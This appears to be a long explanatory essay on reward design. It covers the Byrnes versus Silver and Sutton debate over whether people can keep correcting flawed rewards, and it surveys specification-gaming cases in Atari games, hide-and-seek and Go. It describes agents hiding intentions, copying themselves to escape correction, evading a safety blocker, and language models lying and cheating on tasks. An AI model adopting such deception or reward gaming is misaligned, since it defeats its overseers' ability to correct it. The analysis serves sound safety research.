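Byrnes invented a case that shows how this could work. An agent rewarded for step count straps the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker. The user gets no fitter and complains, so the outer process lowers the weight on steps. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people set goals for each other and change them when they see someone exploiting them. They apply the idea to a well-known thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips turns the planet into them. Under their scheme, signs of human concern would change the reward long before the machine got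 that far.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to write a correct reward. Byrnes's argument depends on the claim that no available reward is close enough to what people want, and Silver and Sutton can accept that claim about any fixed reward. They only need people to notice errors in time and be able to correct them, which is a much lower standard. They also expect physical limits to help somewhat, because an agent that learns from real experiments, such as drug trials, has to wait for the results however clever it is.

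They claim only that people can often correct a bad reward in this way, and say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They concede that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone over long periods, and that agents may be harder to interpret if they move away from human ways of thinking.

### Where the repair cycle could break

Byrnes agrees that repair works now. He calls it the usual agent debugging loop, in which designers train the agent, watch what it does, and if it does the wrong thing, turn it off, change the reward or the environment, and try again. He credits the loop with the impressive results that Silver, Sutton and others have achieved with flawed rewards, and expects it to keep producing better demonstrations and larger profits for a good while.

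He expects it to fail when agents become good enough at planning in the real world. A competent planner that expects its programmers to edit it will allow for that, just as someone who suspects that the cafeteria will be closed packs a lunch. It might hide its intentions while it gathers resources and copies itself elsewhere. He thinks agents would change from profitable products to mortal threats fairly abruptly.

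The loop would also remove warning signs. If an agent tried to hide something dangerous and failed, its developers would train that behaviour away and believe they had fixed the problem.

A small model shows what this does to the agents that people end up accepting. Suppose that each training attempt, independently of the others, yields an agent with acceptable motives with probability g, a visibly bad one with probability v, and a bad one that hides it with probability h. Developers discard the visibly bad agents and try again until one passes. The chance that the accepted agent is secretly bad is then

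h / (g + h)

and v has dropped out. With g at 50 per cent and h at 1 per cent, the chance is about 2 per cent. With g at 5 per cent and h still at 1 per cent, it is about 17 per cent, though each agent is no better at hiding than before. Today's agents presumably have an h near zero, which would explain why the loop works. Real developers do better than this model if they learn from each failure how to raise g, and Silver and Sutton are in effect betting that they can.

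Byrnes thinks g is close to zero for every reward their scheme could reach. As he reads it, the outer process adjusts the weights on, say, 100 inputs such as body mass index, company profits and "likes", though he admits he may be mistaken. If every combination of weights yields a dangerous agent, a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help.

He also does not think that putting feedback at the top avoids the problem, because a strong agent could control the feedback just as it could control a supervisor's "approve" button. An agent told to help someone learn Spanish over five years could steal money to pay for tutors, or bribe or threaten the examiner.

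All of these examples assume an agent that can coerce people or get away with theft. For a weaker agent, many settings of the weights might be acceptable, and the outer process could find them. Neither Byrnes nor Silver and Sutton have shown whether motives acquired at that stage would remain acceptable as the agent becomes more capable.

Sutton has also asked in a talk whether the fear is about the machines themselves, which don't exist yet, or is something people project on to them. Byrnes answers that *Welcome to the Era of Experience* reasons about what future agents will be able to do from their algorithms, and that one can reason about the agents' motives in the same way.

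### Would an agent that games everything become capable?

In the comments under Byrnes's essay, a reader raised the possibility that developers will have to solve specification gaming just to make progress. AlphaZero reached superhuman play in games, where it is easy to build an environment whose reward can't be exploited. This is harder for most valuable work. The reader imagined a million AI researchers trying to automate their own field. If they are rewarded for papers that look good and code that passes the tests, they will produce mostly useless papers and code that meet those criteria, and progress will stall until someone works out how to reward useful research. Goodhart's law would then hold back dangerous agents as well as useful ones, and the solution might also help with safety.

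Byrnes replied with an example in which an agent's owner rewards it by pressing a button. The owner gives the agent $100,000 and tells it to make money. If the owner can later withdraw $1 billion, they wait a year, check for lawbreaking or other misconduct, and only then press the button. The owner doesn't need to understand the work, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. Until the agent can seize the button, this should produce real skill and profits. It wouldn't teach the agent to care about anyone, and Byrnes likens it to getting someone hooked on a drug that only you can make.

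He thinks the scheme would fail for research on AI safety itself, where the owner can't easily tell a correct answer from a convincing one, as the field's long-running disputes suggest.

An agent that discounts rewards by 1 per cent a day values a reward 365 days away at about 2.6 per cent of its size, so a year's delay requires a much more patient agent. Patience also gives Cohen's agent its reason to run the test with the camera. If delayed rewards that people check are the way around Goodhart's law for capabilities, they require the type of agent most likely to plan against those people.

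The reader doubted that the button would scale, because keeping a person in the loop gives up much of the value of automation and may limit the agent to what an expert can judge. They also thought that checking work is usually much easier than doing it, and that if an agent could seize the button but left it alone for a year, that would be strong evidence for optimism.

The argument that gaming blocks progress works only if gaming is pervasive. Language models have improved a great deal while still gaming some of their tasks, so a moderate amount evidently doesn't stop progress. In April 2025, Byrnes expected ordinary debugging to soon cure o3's lying and cheating with no new ideas. His forecast was about how well small repairs work at present levels of skill.

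Another commenter thought the outcome depends on when patching stops working. If it works until AI systems are well past being able to automate safety research, people have a margin of safety. If it fails before AI can automate AI research, developers have to invest in a proper solution. The dangerous case is a failure in between, when AI can speed up its own development but can't yet be trusted to do safety research. A different commenter objected that even an early failure helps only if companies learn from it, and thought they had a poor record of doing so.

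### How much room the search has

Another argument is that the risk depends on how freely the optimiser can search, and that reinforcement learning as a whole is too broad a category to fear. A program that learns from scratch can arrive at any strategy. But if a program starts by imitating people, as AlphaStar did with recorded human games, and then improves only a little, it will mostly do things that people do, so its designers will recognise its strategies and can judge them.

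Byrnes accepts a version of this for language models. Their first stage of training turns observation directly into behaviour, because a model that learns to expect a certain next letter in a text then writes that letter. A model trained on human writing therefore inherits human tendencies, including decency. Google's Gemini seems basically nice, and Byrnes counts this, with caveats, as some real evidence about what Gemini is like.

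Developers can also limit how far later training moves a model from its starting point. A common method subtracts a penalty, and the training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the imitating model, π is the model in training, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's behaviour has departed from π₀'s. This problem has an exact solution. The best π takes each strategy's probability under π₀, multiplies it by e^(R/β), where R is the strategy's reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

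If β = 0.1 and a trick earns one point more than honest work, training raises the trick's odds against honest work by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. A trick that the imitating model would have used once in a billion attempts is then used about once in 45,000. Under this argument, a loophole that no human would think of therefore stays rare.

If the trick is one that people do use, such as copying the answers, and the imitating model tries it once in a thousand attempts, the same factor raises that rate to about 96 per cent. Starting from human examples keeps strategies recognisable, but recognisable strategies include cheating. Designers would still reject it, though they would spot it more easily than a strategy unlike anything people do.

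The penalty also suppresses good ideas. A good strategy that the imitator would use once in a billion attempts, and that earns the same extra point, stays at one in 45,000. If the developers halve β to make it more common, it rises to about one attempt in three, and so does any equally rare loophole that earns the same reward. Byrnes notes that when developers drop the penalty and optimize hard against a learned reward, language models tend to produce high-scoring gibberish, such as one word repeated over and over, which shows no dangerous competence.

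Silver and Sutton consider the loss of novelty a decisive objection to training on human judgement. They argue that such training limits what an agent can discover, and that only learning from experience can remove the limit. An agent trained to reason like people from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on people from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. Getting past either explanation required testing ideas against the world.

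Byrnes thinks Silver and Sutton are right about the ceiling and draws the opposite conclusion. He points out that another DeepMind team, which works on a training method called MONA, has used strikingly similar language to describe agents whose effective strategies people can't understand, but as something to avoid. Byrnes calls the strength and the danger of such agents "two sides of the same coin". He considers MONA too limiting, and reluctantly agrees with Silver and Sutton that agents probably need long-term goals to become generally capable.

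AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving theorems, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and went on to generate about 100 million of its own. Silver and Sutton say its way of proving theorems is quite different from a human mathematician's. So starting from human examples doesn't guarantee that strategies stay recognisable after enough search. The unfamiliar methods did no harm, because a program checks every step of a formal proof, and a strange proof that passes is still valid. When the reward measures exactly what the designers want, a strategy can be new without being dangerous.

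An agent can also find original strategies without finding unwanted ones when it acts in a small environment. Nobody could predict the chess strategies of MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, by reading its source code, except that they would probably win. Yet MuZero in its original form had no way to deceive its designers about its task, and it was safe because it could affect so little. These limits don't make an agent less original within them, but they do rule out the open-ended work in the world that Silver and Sutton want from their agents.

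### The questions of fact

The disagreements come down largely to these questions, some of which experiments could answer now.

1. When reward and task come apart, which do trained agents choose? Turner's 70 per cent test is one way to find out. A clear result for reward would strengthen Cohen's case a good deal and Byrnes's only a little.
2. As planners improve, does explicit search on the reward do more of the work, or do learned estimates? Gwern's argument gains force in the first case.
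3. How often does a reward that people can actually build produce an agent with motives they could live with? Byrnes's answer is almost never. Silver and Sutton need it to happen often enough for trial and error to find such a reward.
4. Do agents learn to hide bad behaviour while people can still switch them off, and does training against the visible kind reduce the hidden kind?
5. At what level of skill does specification gaming start to hold an agent back, if it ever does? The answer decides whether commercial pressure pushes developers towards a real solution or lets them postpone it.
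6. Which kinds of work can people check reliably, given a year to look? Profits probably qualify. Byrnes thinks arguments about AI safety don't, and his critics think he underrates checking.
7. How far from human examples does an agent have to go before it is worth the cost of building, and do loopholes turn up sooner than good ideas on the way there?

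## Game-playing agents rewarded with points

Much of the early evidence on these questions comes from video games. Games already have scores, so researchers can use the points as the reward without writing a reward function. They mostly trained agents on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, in an emulator, a program that imitates the console on a modern computer. Game companies chose the points for human players, who usually also want to finish the level or win the race. An agent trained on points alone gets no reward for finishing unless finishing earns points.

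The famous cases date from 2016 to 2018. The agents were small neural networks by today's standards, and most began by playing at random.

### The CoastRunners boat

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Their team had included it in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that a player's score would reflect the informal goal of finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it.

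The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way up the course. The agent still did well at the task as the reward defined it, scoring about 20 per cent more on average than human players and more than any boat could earn by completing the course normally.

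Krakovna and colleagues later classed the targets as badly designed reward shaping. The points did change which policy was best, as bad shaping does, but they were already part of the game, and OpenAI hadn't added them to help the agent learn. The mistake was to rely on the game's points as the reward.

Clark and Amodei suggested three remedies. The agent could learn from human demonstrations, since nearly everyone would try to finish the race. People could rate its attempts, and a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough. Or it could train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is to finish. They noted that an agent trained this last way might meet only small penalties for driving off the road and conclude that leaving the road never matters much. They did not report testing any of the three on the boat, so the case shows that an ordinary agent exploited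 a gap between the score and the intended goal, but not how hard that gap would have been to close.

### Two exploits in Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours to complete each level while enemies give chase. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used it as one of eight Atari games to test whether a simple method from the 1970s could match a more specialised one from OpenAI. (This is Frank Hutter, not Cohen's co-author.) The training objective was to maximise the game's score.

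Both methods are evolution strategies, which don't use the step-by-step updates of the policy-gradient formula. The older method starts from one network with about 1.7 million parameters. It makes 798 copies, adds random noise to each, and has every copy play one game. It then averages the 50 best copies into a new network, giving the better ones more weight, and repeats. The total score of a game is the only signal, so points scored late in the game count as much as early ones. The researchers let each game continue after the agent lost a life so that it could learn strategies that span several lives.

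One agent did learn such a strategy. After collecting some points, it stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so it could keep repeating the cycle.

The other exploit used a bug. The agent completed the first level and then hopped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not advance to the second round, for a reason the researchers did not understand. Instead, the platforms started to blink and the score quickly rose to nearly 1 million points within the time limit.

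People often repeat that figure without the researchers' qualification that 22 of 30 runs of the same network, from slightly different starting conditions, ended with a low score. Each Q*bert result in the table is an average over 30 such runs. The researchers trained three networks with each method and ranked them by score at each time point, so a row does not necessarily show the same network throughout.

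| | Older method, 1 hour | Older method, 5 hours | OpenAI's method, 1 hour | OpenAI's method, 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network | 8,000 | 263,242 | 8,275 | 12,775 |
| Middle network | 6,625 | 16,673 | 1,400 | 5,075 |
| Worst network | 5,850 | 5,137 | 1,250 | 4,300 |

Eight scores near a million and 22 low ones would average about 260,000, which matches the best network's score after five hours. No network came close to that after one hour. This gives a small comparison of the same task with less and more search, which anecdotes usually lack. With more search, one of the three networks found the bug, although the researchers had trained all three in exactly the same way.

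Chrabaszcz and colleagues left the game unpatched. They listed the discovery of bugs that led to "unprecedented high scores" among the paper's contributions, which is reasonable for a test of search methods.

Some of their other agents played strangely without exploiting anything. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most of the agents dived to the bottom and shot left and right until they ran out of oxygen. This scored higher than random play but far lower than good play, and the researchers attributed the behavior to the search getting stuck.

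### The key in Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge the player explores a series of chambers, collecting keys and diamonds and avoiding traps. An agent that acts at random earns a reward only about once in half a million steps, so ordinary trial and error gives it very little to learn from. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) instead used a recording of one human game that scored 71,500 points, made with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. They started the agent near the end of the recording and let it learn from there. Each time at least 20 per cent of its attempts matched or beat the recorded score from that point, they moved the start a little earlier, until the agent was playing the whole game.

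After about 50 billion frames of training, the agent scored 74,500. It mostly followed the human player's recorded route and beat the player's score by picking up more diamonds. A little over four minutes into the video of its play, a key it had already taken reappeared, and the agent used it to proceed in a way the human player had not.

Many people know this as a case of an agent exploiting a flaw in the emulator, which is how OpenAI described it in the notes accompanying the code. In the paper, Salimans and Chen instead call the returning key "a feature of the game that was unknown to us". *Specification Gaming Examples*, the spreadsheet behind Krakovna's list, still includes the case, with a remark that the returning key may be intentional. If it is, the agent only found a rule of the game that the researchers had missed. Either way, the researchers had said that the game score was "what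 we care about", so by their own standard nothing needed fixing.

Later work on Montezuma's Revenge produced clearer examples. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes agents trained with Go-Explore, a method that returns to promising places it has already reached and explores from there. Losing a life carries no penalty in the game, so the agent learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or to return to a room's entrance more quickly. It often reached the treasure room, the last before the next level, with no lives in reserve. A bug in the emulated game stops a player on the last life from advancing, so sacrificing lives ended up blocking the agent's progress.

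The Go-Explore researchers also found a bug that penalized the agent. The score rolls over when it passes 1 million, and the emulator's software treated this as a loss of a million points. After they patched it, the agent beat the human record of 1.2 million. No earlier agent had scored nearly enough to trigger the bug. The spreadsheet records another bug that Go-Explore found, in which a particular sequence of actions lets the agent stay in the treasure room indefinitely and collect unlimited points.

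### Losing lives on purpose in Road Runner

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that a coyote chases along a road. The bird earns points by eating seed and knocking out the coyote. Several agents had already learned to die on purpose in this game before Saunders, Sastry and colleagues studied it in *Trial without Error* (2017). By dying at a precise moment, an agent repeats part of Level 1, where it earns more points than it can on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

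Road Runner differs from CoastRunners because dying raises the agent's score only while it is bad at Level 2. In CoastRunners, no normal lap could score as much as circling the lagoon, so a better learner would still have circled. Saunders and colleagues call the Road Runner strategy a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it but a better strategy exists, and they say a human player would never get stuck there. More search should therefore eliminate it. Since the Q*bert bug appeared with more search, the cases don't all support the view that better algorithms game their rewards more.

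The team was studying whether a person could stop an agent from ever making a disastrous mistake during training, and had little interest in the score. Atari researchers do not normally care how often an agent dies, so the team chose to count losing a life on Level 1 as a catastrophe. A person then watched a new agent play for about four and a half hours and blocked any action about to get the bird killed. A network called the Blocker learned to imitate those decisions and took over the blocking.

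The first version of the Blocker worked for about 16 million frames. The agent then found another way to die for points, in a part of the screen that looked different from the Blocker's training examples, and its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no supervision. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled examples among the 20,000 frames they had used, then retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 with no supervision, but never reached zero.

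They also tried leaving the agent unblocked and penalising each death by more points than it could earn in a whole game, but its death rate did not seem to be approaching zero either. In Pong, where the team investigated the cause, the agent kept forgetting how bad the penalised outcome was and had to relearn it.

### High scores that fail on easier games

All these agents played the same game in testing as in training. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on easier versions of the games they had trained on. They wrote software that changes values in a running game's memory. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs to rescue her joey, they removed the monkeys and falling coconuts that kill her.

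The team tested ten kinds of agent on 17 games and about 30 variations of them, and every kind scored significantly lower on the variations overall. About 130 people also practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and one variation for 15 minutes each. Across 15 games, people improved on 13 of the variations, did slightly worse on one, and did clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. Most of the agents did much worse on the variations. Agents trained with a method called IMPALA held up best among the standard ones, but still lost more than half their score on 10 of the 15 games.

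The comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast between agents and people. Delfosse and colleagues chose those 15 variations because they had found that most agents did badly on them and expected people to cope. The result shows that such failures are easy to find in many games, but it doesn't show how likely an arbitrary simplification is to make an agent fail.

The mechanism is clearest in Pong, where the computer opponent moves its paddle up or down towards the ball, so the paddle's height closely tracks the ball's. Agents learned to rely on the opponent's position to judge where the ball would be. When the researchers froze the opponent's paddle while the ball was travelling towards the agent, the agent played worse, although the ball was in full view.

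The Pong agent's reliance on watching the opponent is a kind of misgeneralisation, because the flaw shows only when that cue stops working. It is not specification gaming, since the points match the purpose of the game, the agent earned them by winning rallies, and watching the opponent earned no more than watching the ball would have. It is harder to say whether this is goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense, because a falling score can equally come from an agent that has lost its skills. Delfosse and colleagues call the agents' policies misaligned, but for most of the games their evidence consists of scores, which cannot distinguish a misgeneralised goal from lost skills.

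Kangaroo is an exception. The researchers mention that agents in that game put killing enemies ahead of rescuing the joey, but they give no figures. The game awards points for punching monkeys, so this happens in training under the written reward, much as the boat's circling did.

The distinction affects what a designer should do. Training the Pong agent against opponents that move differently would probably help it, but a better reward would not. The study shows that a high score is weak evidence that an agent has learned the intended task, but it is not evidence that search exploits rewards.

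### A list without a denominator

The exploits above turned up in games that millions of people have played, but they don't show how often training ends in one.

The usual starting point is Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*. A copy saved in April 2024 has roughly 60 cases, about as many as in 2020, though the list may have grown since. Its length depends on how many people submit examples through a public form and which examples Krakovna accepts, not on how many agents people trained. The rate of gaming would be 10 per cent if the 60 cases came from 600 training runs, but one in 10,000 if they came from 600,000.

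The entries also vary widely. They include a program from the 1990s that learned to land simulated aircraft by exploiting overflow errors, and a program-repair tool that made a sorting routine return an empty list, which counted as sorted. At least eight entries concern agents rewarded with a video game's score. Two of these describe the Q*bert exploits, which come from a single paper, and two are from Montezuma's Revenge, including the key that may not be a flaw. Another describes a pinball agent that nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch.

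If an unwanted strategy is one that its designers rejected, not all the well-known cases qualify. Clark and Amodei rejected the boat's behaviour, but the Q*bert researchers publicised theirs, and Salimans and Chen were content with the key. Saunders and colleagues rejected the deaths in Road Runner because they had set up their experiment to forbid deaths.

Measuring how often game-playing agents find exploits would require choosing the games and training methods in advance, defining what counts as an exploit, and inspecting every trained agent, including those that do nothing unusual. No study appears to have done this. Chrabaszcz and colleagues came closest, though they weren't trying to measure a rate. They chose eight games in advance to cover a range of difficulty and found two clear exploits, both in the same game. But they were picking out behaviour that interested them, and eight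 games is a tiny sample. Experimenters who deliberately plant flaws in a reward can count how often agents find them, but the experimenters decide how many flaws there are. Evaluators now publish rates of cheating by language-model agents, and Rogero (2026) collects many of them in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, measures how often people design rewards badly. The researchers asked 30 reinforcement learning experts to train the best agent they could in a small grid world. The goal is for the agent to spend as few of its 200 steps hungry as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Each expert chose the learning algorithm, its settings and the reward.

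Of the 30 experts, 53 per cent wrote a reward whose best policy departed significantly from the task. The experts tended to use the reward to grade how good each situation was, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time.

Rewards can rank an agent's states in the right order and still favor the wrong behavior. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step when it is fed, 0.8 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 when it is both, and that food and water are six moves apart. The agent eats for about 10 steps before it gets thirsty, walks six steps to the water earning nothing, and walks six steps back earning 0.8 each. That makes 14.8 points in 22 steps, or about 0.67 per step, and less if it gets thirsty again on the way. An agent that stays beside the water and keeps drinking earns more than 0.7 per step and never eats. To prevent this, the designer would have to lower the 0.8, although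 it looks like fair credit for partial progress toward eating.

The 53 per cent figure is the best available evidence that flawed rewards are common even when experts write them for a simple task. It does not measure how often agents exploit those flaws, because a flawed reward does harm only if training leads the agent to the policy that the flaw favours. The experts could watch their agents learn and adjust the reward until the results looked good, so some flawed rewards may have survived because the learner was too weak to find the policy that scored highest. Booth and colleagues found that 68 per cent of the experts had fitted their reward too closely to their chosen algorithm or settings, so a reward that seemed to work might have failed with a different learner.

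## Game-playing agents rewarded for winning

The boat in CoastRunners circled because it was rewarded for points rather than for finishing the race. Designers can avoid that problem by rewarding the result of the game instead of points, as they usually do in board games. An agent rewarded only for winning may still find a strategy its designers would want to remove. In each case, it matters whether winning was what the designers really wanted and whether they kept the winning strategy after seeing it.

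### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave DeepMind's AlphaZero the rules of chess, shogi and Go and started it from random play. It received a reward only when a game ended, scoring +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

A neural network and a search turn that one number into a choice of move. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v. The tree search favours moves that the network rates as likely, that lead to positions with a high v, and that it has not yet tried often. It then tends to play the move it tried most. After the game, training adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

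(z − v)² − π · log p

Here z is the actual result and π is how often the search tried each move. The first term pushes the estimate towards z, and the second pushes the move probabilities towards π. The full formula has a third term, which keeps the network's settings from growing too large.

In 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It was free to find any strategy, yet it discovered by itself the twelve openings that human players use most, and played each of them often in training. The researchers used almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, and did not have to design a new reward for any of them. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that one system could be both general and strong.

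The best-known novel move came from its predecessor, AlphaGo, which learned from human games before training against itself. DeepMind puts the chance of anyone playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. A program that only imitated people would hardly ever have chosen it, and AlphaGo needed search to find it. Two games later, Lee Sedol played the equally unlikely Move 78 and won the game. A strategy's rarity among human players is therefore poor evidence that it exploits a loophole. The designers were delighted with Move 37, and ten years later Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, still credits that "single creative play" with showing that AI was ready for scientific problems.

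Most observers thought AlphaGo's move 167, in the same game as Move 37, was an error, according to Hasegawa-Johnson's lecture slides *Reward Hacking*. Later analysis suggested that the move had greatly raised AlphaGo's chance of a very narrow win. The Go professional An Younggil proposed reading such slack-looking moves as "a declaration of victory".

Gwern described the same habit of giving up territory to make a win safer, and a hypothetical example shows how it arises. Suppose a cautious move wins 95 per cent of the time, by half a point, and an ambitious one wins 90 per cent of the time, by 20 points. Losses are by 10 points in both cases. An agent rewarded only for winning would choose the cautious move, even though the ambitious one has a much better average margin.

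| Move | Average result (+1 or −1) | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.90 | about 0 |
| Ambitious | 0.80 | 17 points |

Given a choice between a cautious move and an ambitious one that would win by more points but lose twice as many games, AlphaGo would choose the cautious move, while a program rewarded for its margin would choose the ambitious one. AlphaGo's designers wanted wins, so its choice suited them. Someone building a program to teach beginners might well object to half-point wins full of moves that give territory away, and the same reward would then be a proxy for what they wanted.

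AlphaZero, like MuZero, could only make legal moves, so it could win only by playing the game.

### Hide-and-seek in a simulated room

A physics simulator allows much more than its designers intend. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could push objects and lock them in place. At each step of play, each hider earned +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. The first 40 per cent of each game was a preparation phase without reward, in which the seekers could not move. An agent that strayed too far outside the play area got −10.

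The researchers never rewarded anyone for touching a box. The agents learned to use the objects anyway, because each team's progress gave the other a new problem:

1. The hiders ran away and the seekers chased them.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to get over the walls.
4. Ten million games later, the hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them before building.
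5. By 380 million games, the seekers had found another way in. They used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then rode the box to the shelter.
6. The hiders learned to lock every box first.

The fifth strategy, "box surfing", works because the simulator lets an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it is standing on the ground. An agent on top of a box can therefore grip it, push, and slide along with it, which nobody can do with a real box. Quanta Magazine reported that the team had predicted hiding, chasing and forts, but not surfing. Baker and colleagues had thought the fourth stage was the last. A team that stopped training at 200 million games would have seen no surfing, and might have concluded that the simulator was sound. Batch size also mattered, as runs that learned from much smaller batches of experience never reached the fourth stage.

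The trade site Packt Hub lists several other exploits the agents found. Some hiders abused the contact physics to push ramps out of the play area. Seekers learned to run a ramp at a wall at the right angle and launch themselves. Before the researchers penalised leaving the area, a hider would occasionally take a box and run with it endlessly. This explains the −10 penalty, which has nothing to do with hiding or seeking.

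The designers presented box surfing as one of six stages in a progression they were proud of, but in their discussion they also listed it among the "unwanted behaviors" that future work should learn to prevent. Both responses make sense because they wanted to find out whether competition could teach agents skills that matter to people. Surfing is impressive evidence that competition keeps producing new strategies, but the skill is useless outside that simulator. OpenAI wrote in its own account that agents "quite often" exploit an environment or its physics in unintended ways. This is a judgement by people who had watched many training runs, and they gave no count.

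### Winning through the opponent's weakness

An agent can also win by exploiting a flaw in its opponent. A clear example is the tic-tac-toe program that crashed its opponents, which Byrnes finds harmless. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) traces it to a 1997 graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students entered programs in a five-in-a-row contest. One entry was an evolved neural network whose move encoding happened to allow enormous coordinates. When it played a faraway move, rival programs enlarged their representation of the board to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

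The reward here was the actual match result rather than a proxy score. Under the contest's rules, a program could win by doing something nobody would call playing tic-tac-toe. Lehman and colleagues group the story with cases in which evolution found software bugs, separately from the surprising solutions they consider legitimate. They don't record whether the class let the wins stand.

KataGo is a Go program that learned much as AlphaZero did and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary exploited a weakness in KataGo only through its moves in the game. In ordinary self-play, a program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network. The adversary used KataGo's network instead, so its search looked for positions in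 which KataGo in particular would go wrong. It started from random play and trained against progressively stronger versions of KataGo.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner and scattered stray stones across the rest of the board. KataGo passed when any human would have judged it far ahead, and the adversary then passed too, which ended the game.

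Human players would then agree that the stray stones were dead, remove them, and award KataGo the win. The match instead used a standard computer scoring rule, which has no such step and gives no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The adversary won because it held a corner with no enemy stones in it, while every area KataGo held still contained some.

KataGo blundered by passing in a position where passing lost the game. The loss looks like a trick of the scoring rule, and some people argued that KataGo had only behaved as a polite human would. Wang and colleagues answer that they had switched off the options that make KataGo play in a human way, and that it had trained on this scoring rule among others. The rule explains why the result seems wrong to a Go player, but not why KataGo passed.

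The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and the first adversary lost all 1,000 games it played. They trained another against the patched version. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring, without exploiting any scoring technicality. KataGo often rated its chances of winning above 99 per cent until a move or so before the end.

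| KataGo's search per move | Games the second adversary won |
|---|---|
| None | 100 per cent of 1,048 |
| 4,096 positions | 95.7 per cent of 1,052 |
| 10 million positions | 72 per cent of 50 |

KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at the middle search setting, and the highest setting takes over an hour a move on good home hardware. More search helped KataGo against the method, but not enough to stop it from working. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the game records and won over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, including one in which the bot had a nine-stone head start.

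Both adversaries beat KataGo, which beats professionals, yet both lose to human amateurs. Beating one particular opponent is therefore a very bad proxy for playing Go well, even though each game has an exact result. A designer who wanted a strong player but trained only against a frozen champion could end up with an agent that any club member would defeat. Self-play reduces this risk because an opponent that keeps learning stops losing to the same trick.

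Self-play doesn't remove the risk of exploitable weaknesses. KataGo was trained by self-play, and Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to beat it using weaknesses that, as far as they know, no one had exploited in years of use by enthusiasts and professionals. KataGo's developers then began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from ring positions, and the adversary stopped winning. After further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against the improved program at 4,096 search visits per move. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually fragile in this respect.

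The attackers wanted to win by any legal means, and they kept what they found. The same games showed KataGo's developers a defect in their program. KataGo gained nothing by losing its ring, so the defect was not specification gaming. Like the Pong agent that relied on its opponent's paddle, KataGo played well until someone took it outside the situations its training had covered.

### What designers add to winning

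In longer games and games that involve people, designers rarely limit the reward to plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. They have added to it for different reasons.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five characters each try to destroy the other's main building, and a game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions. The standard setting in the paper's comparison runs made rewards fade over roughly three minutes. At that rate, a win 45 minutes away counts for less than a millionth of its value. An agent rewarded only for winning would therefore have almost no reason to prefer one action to another early in the game, which would make it hard to learn.

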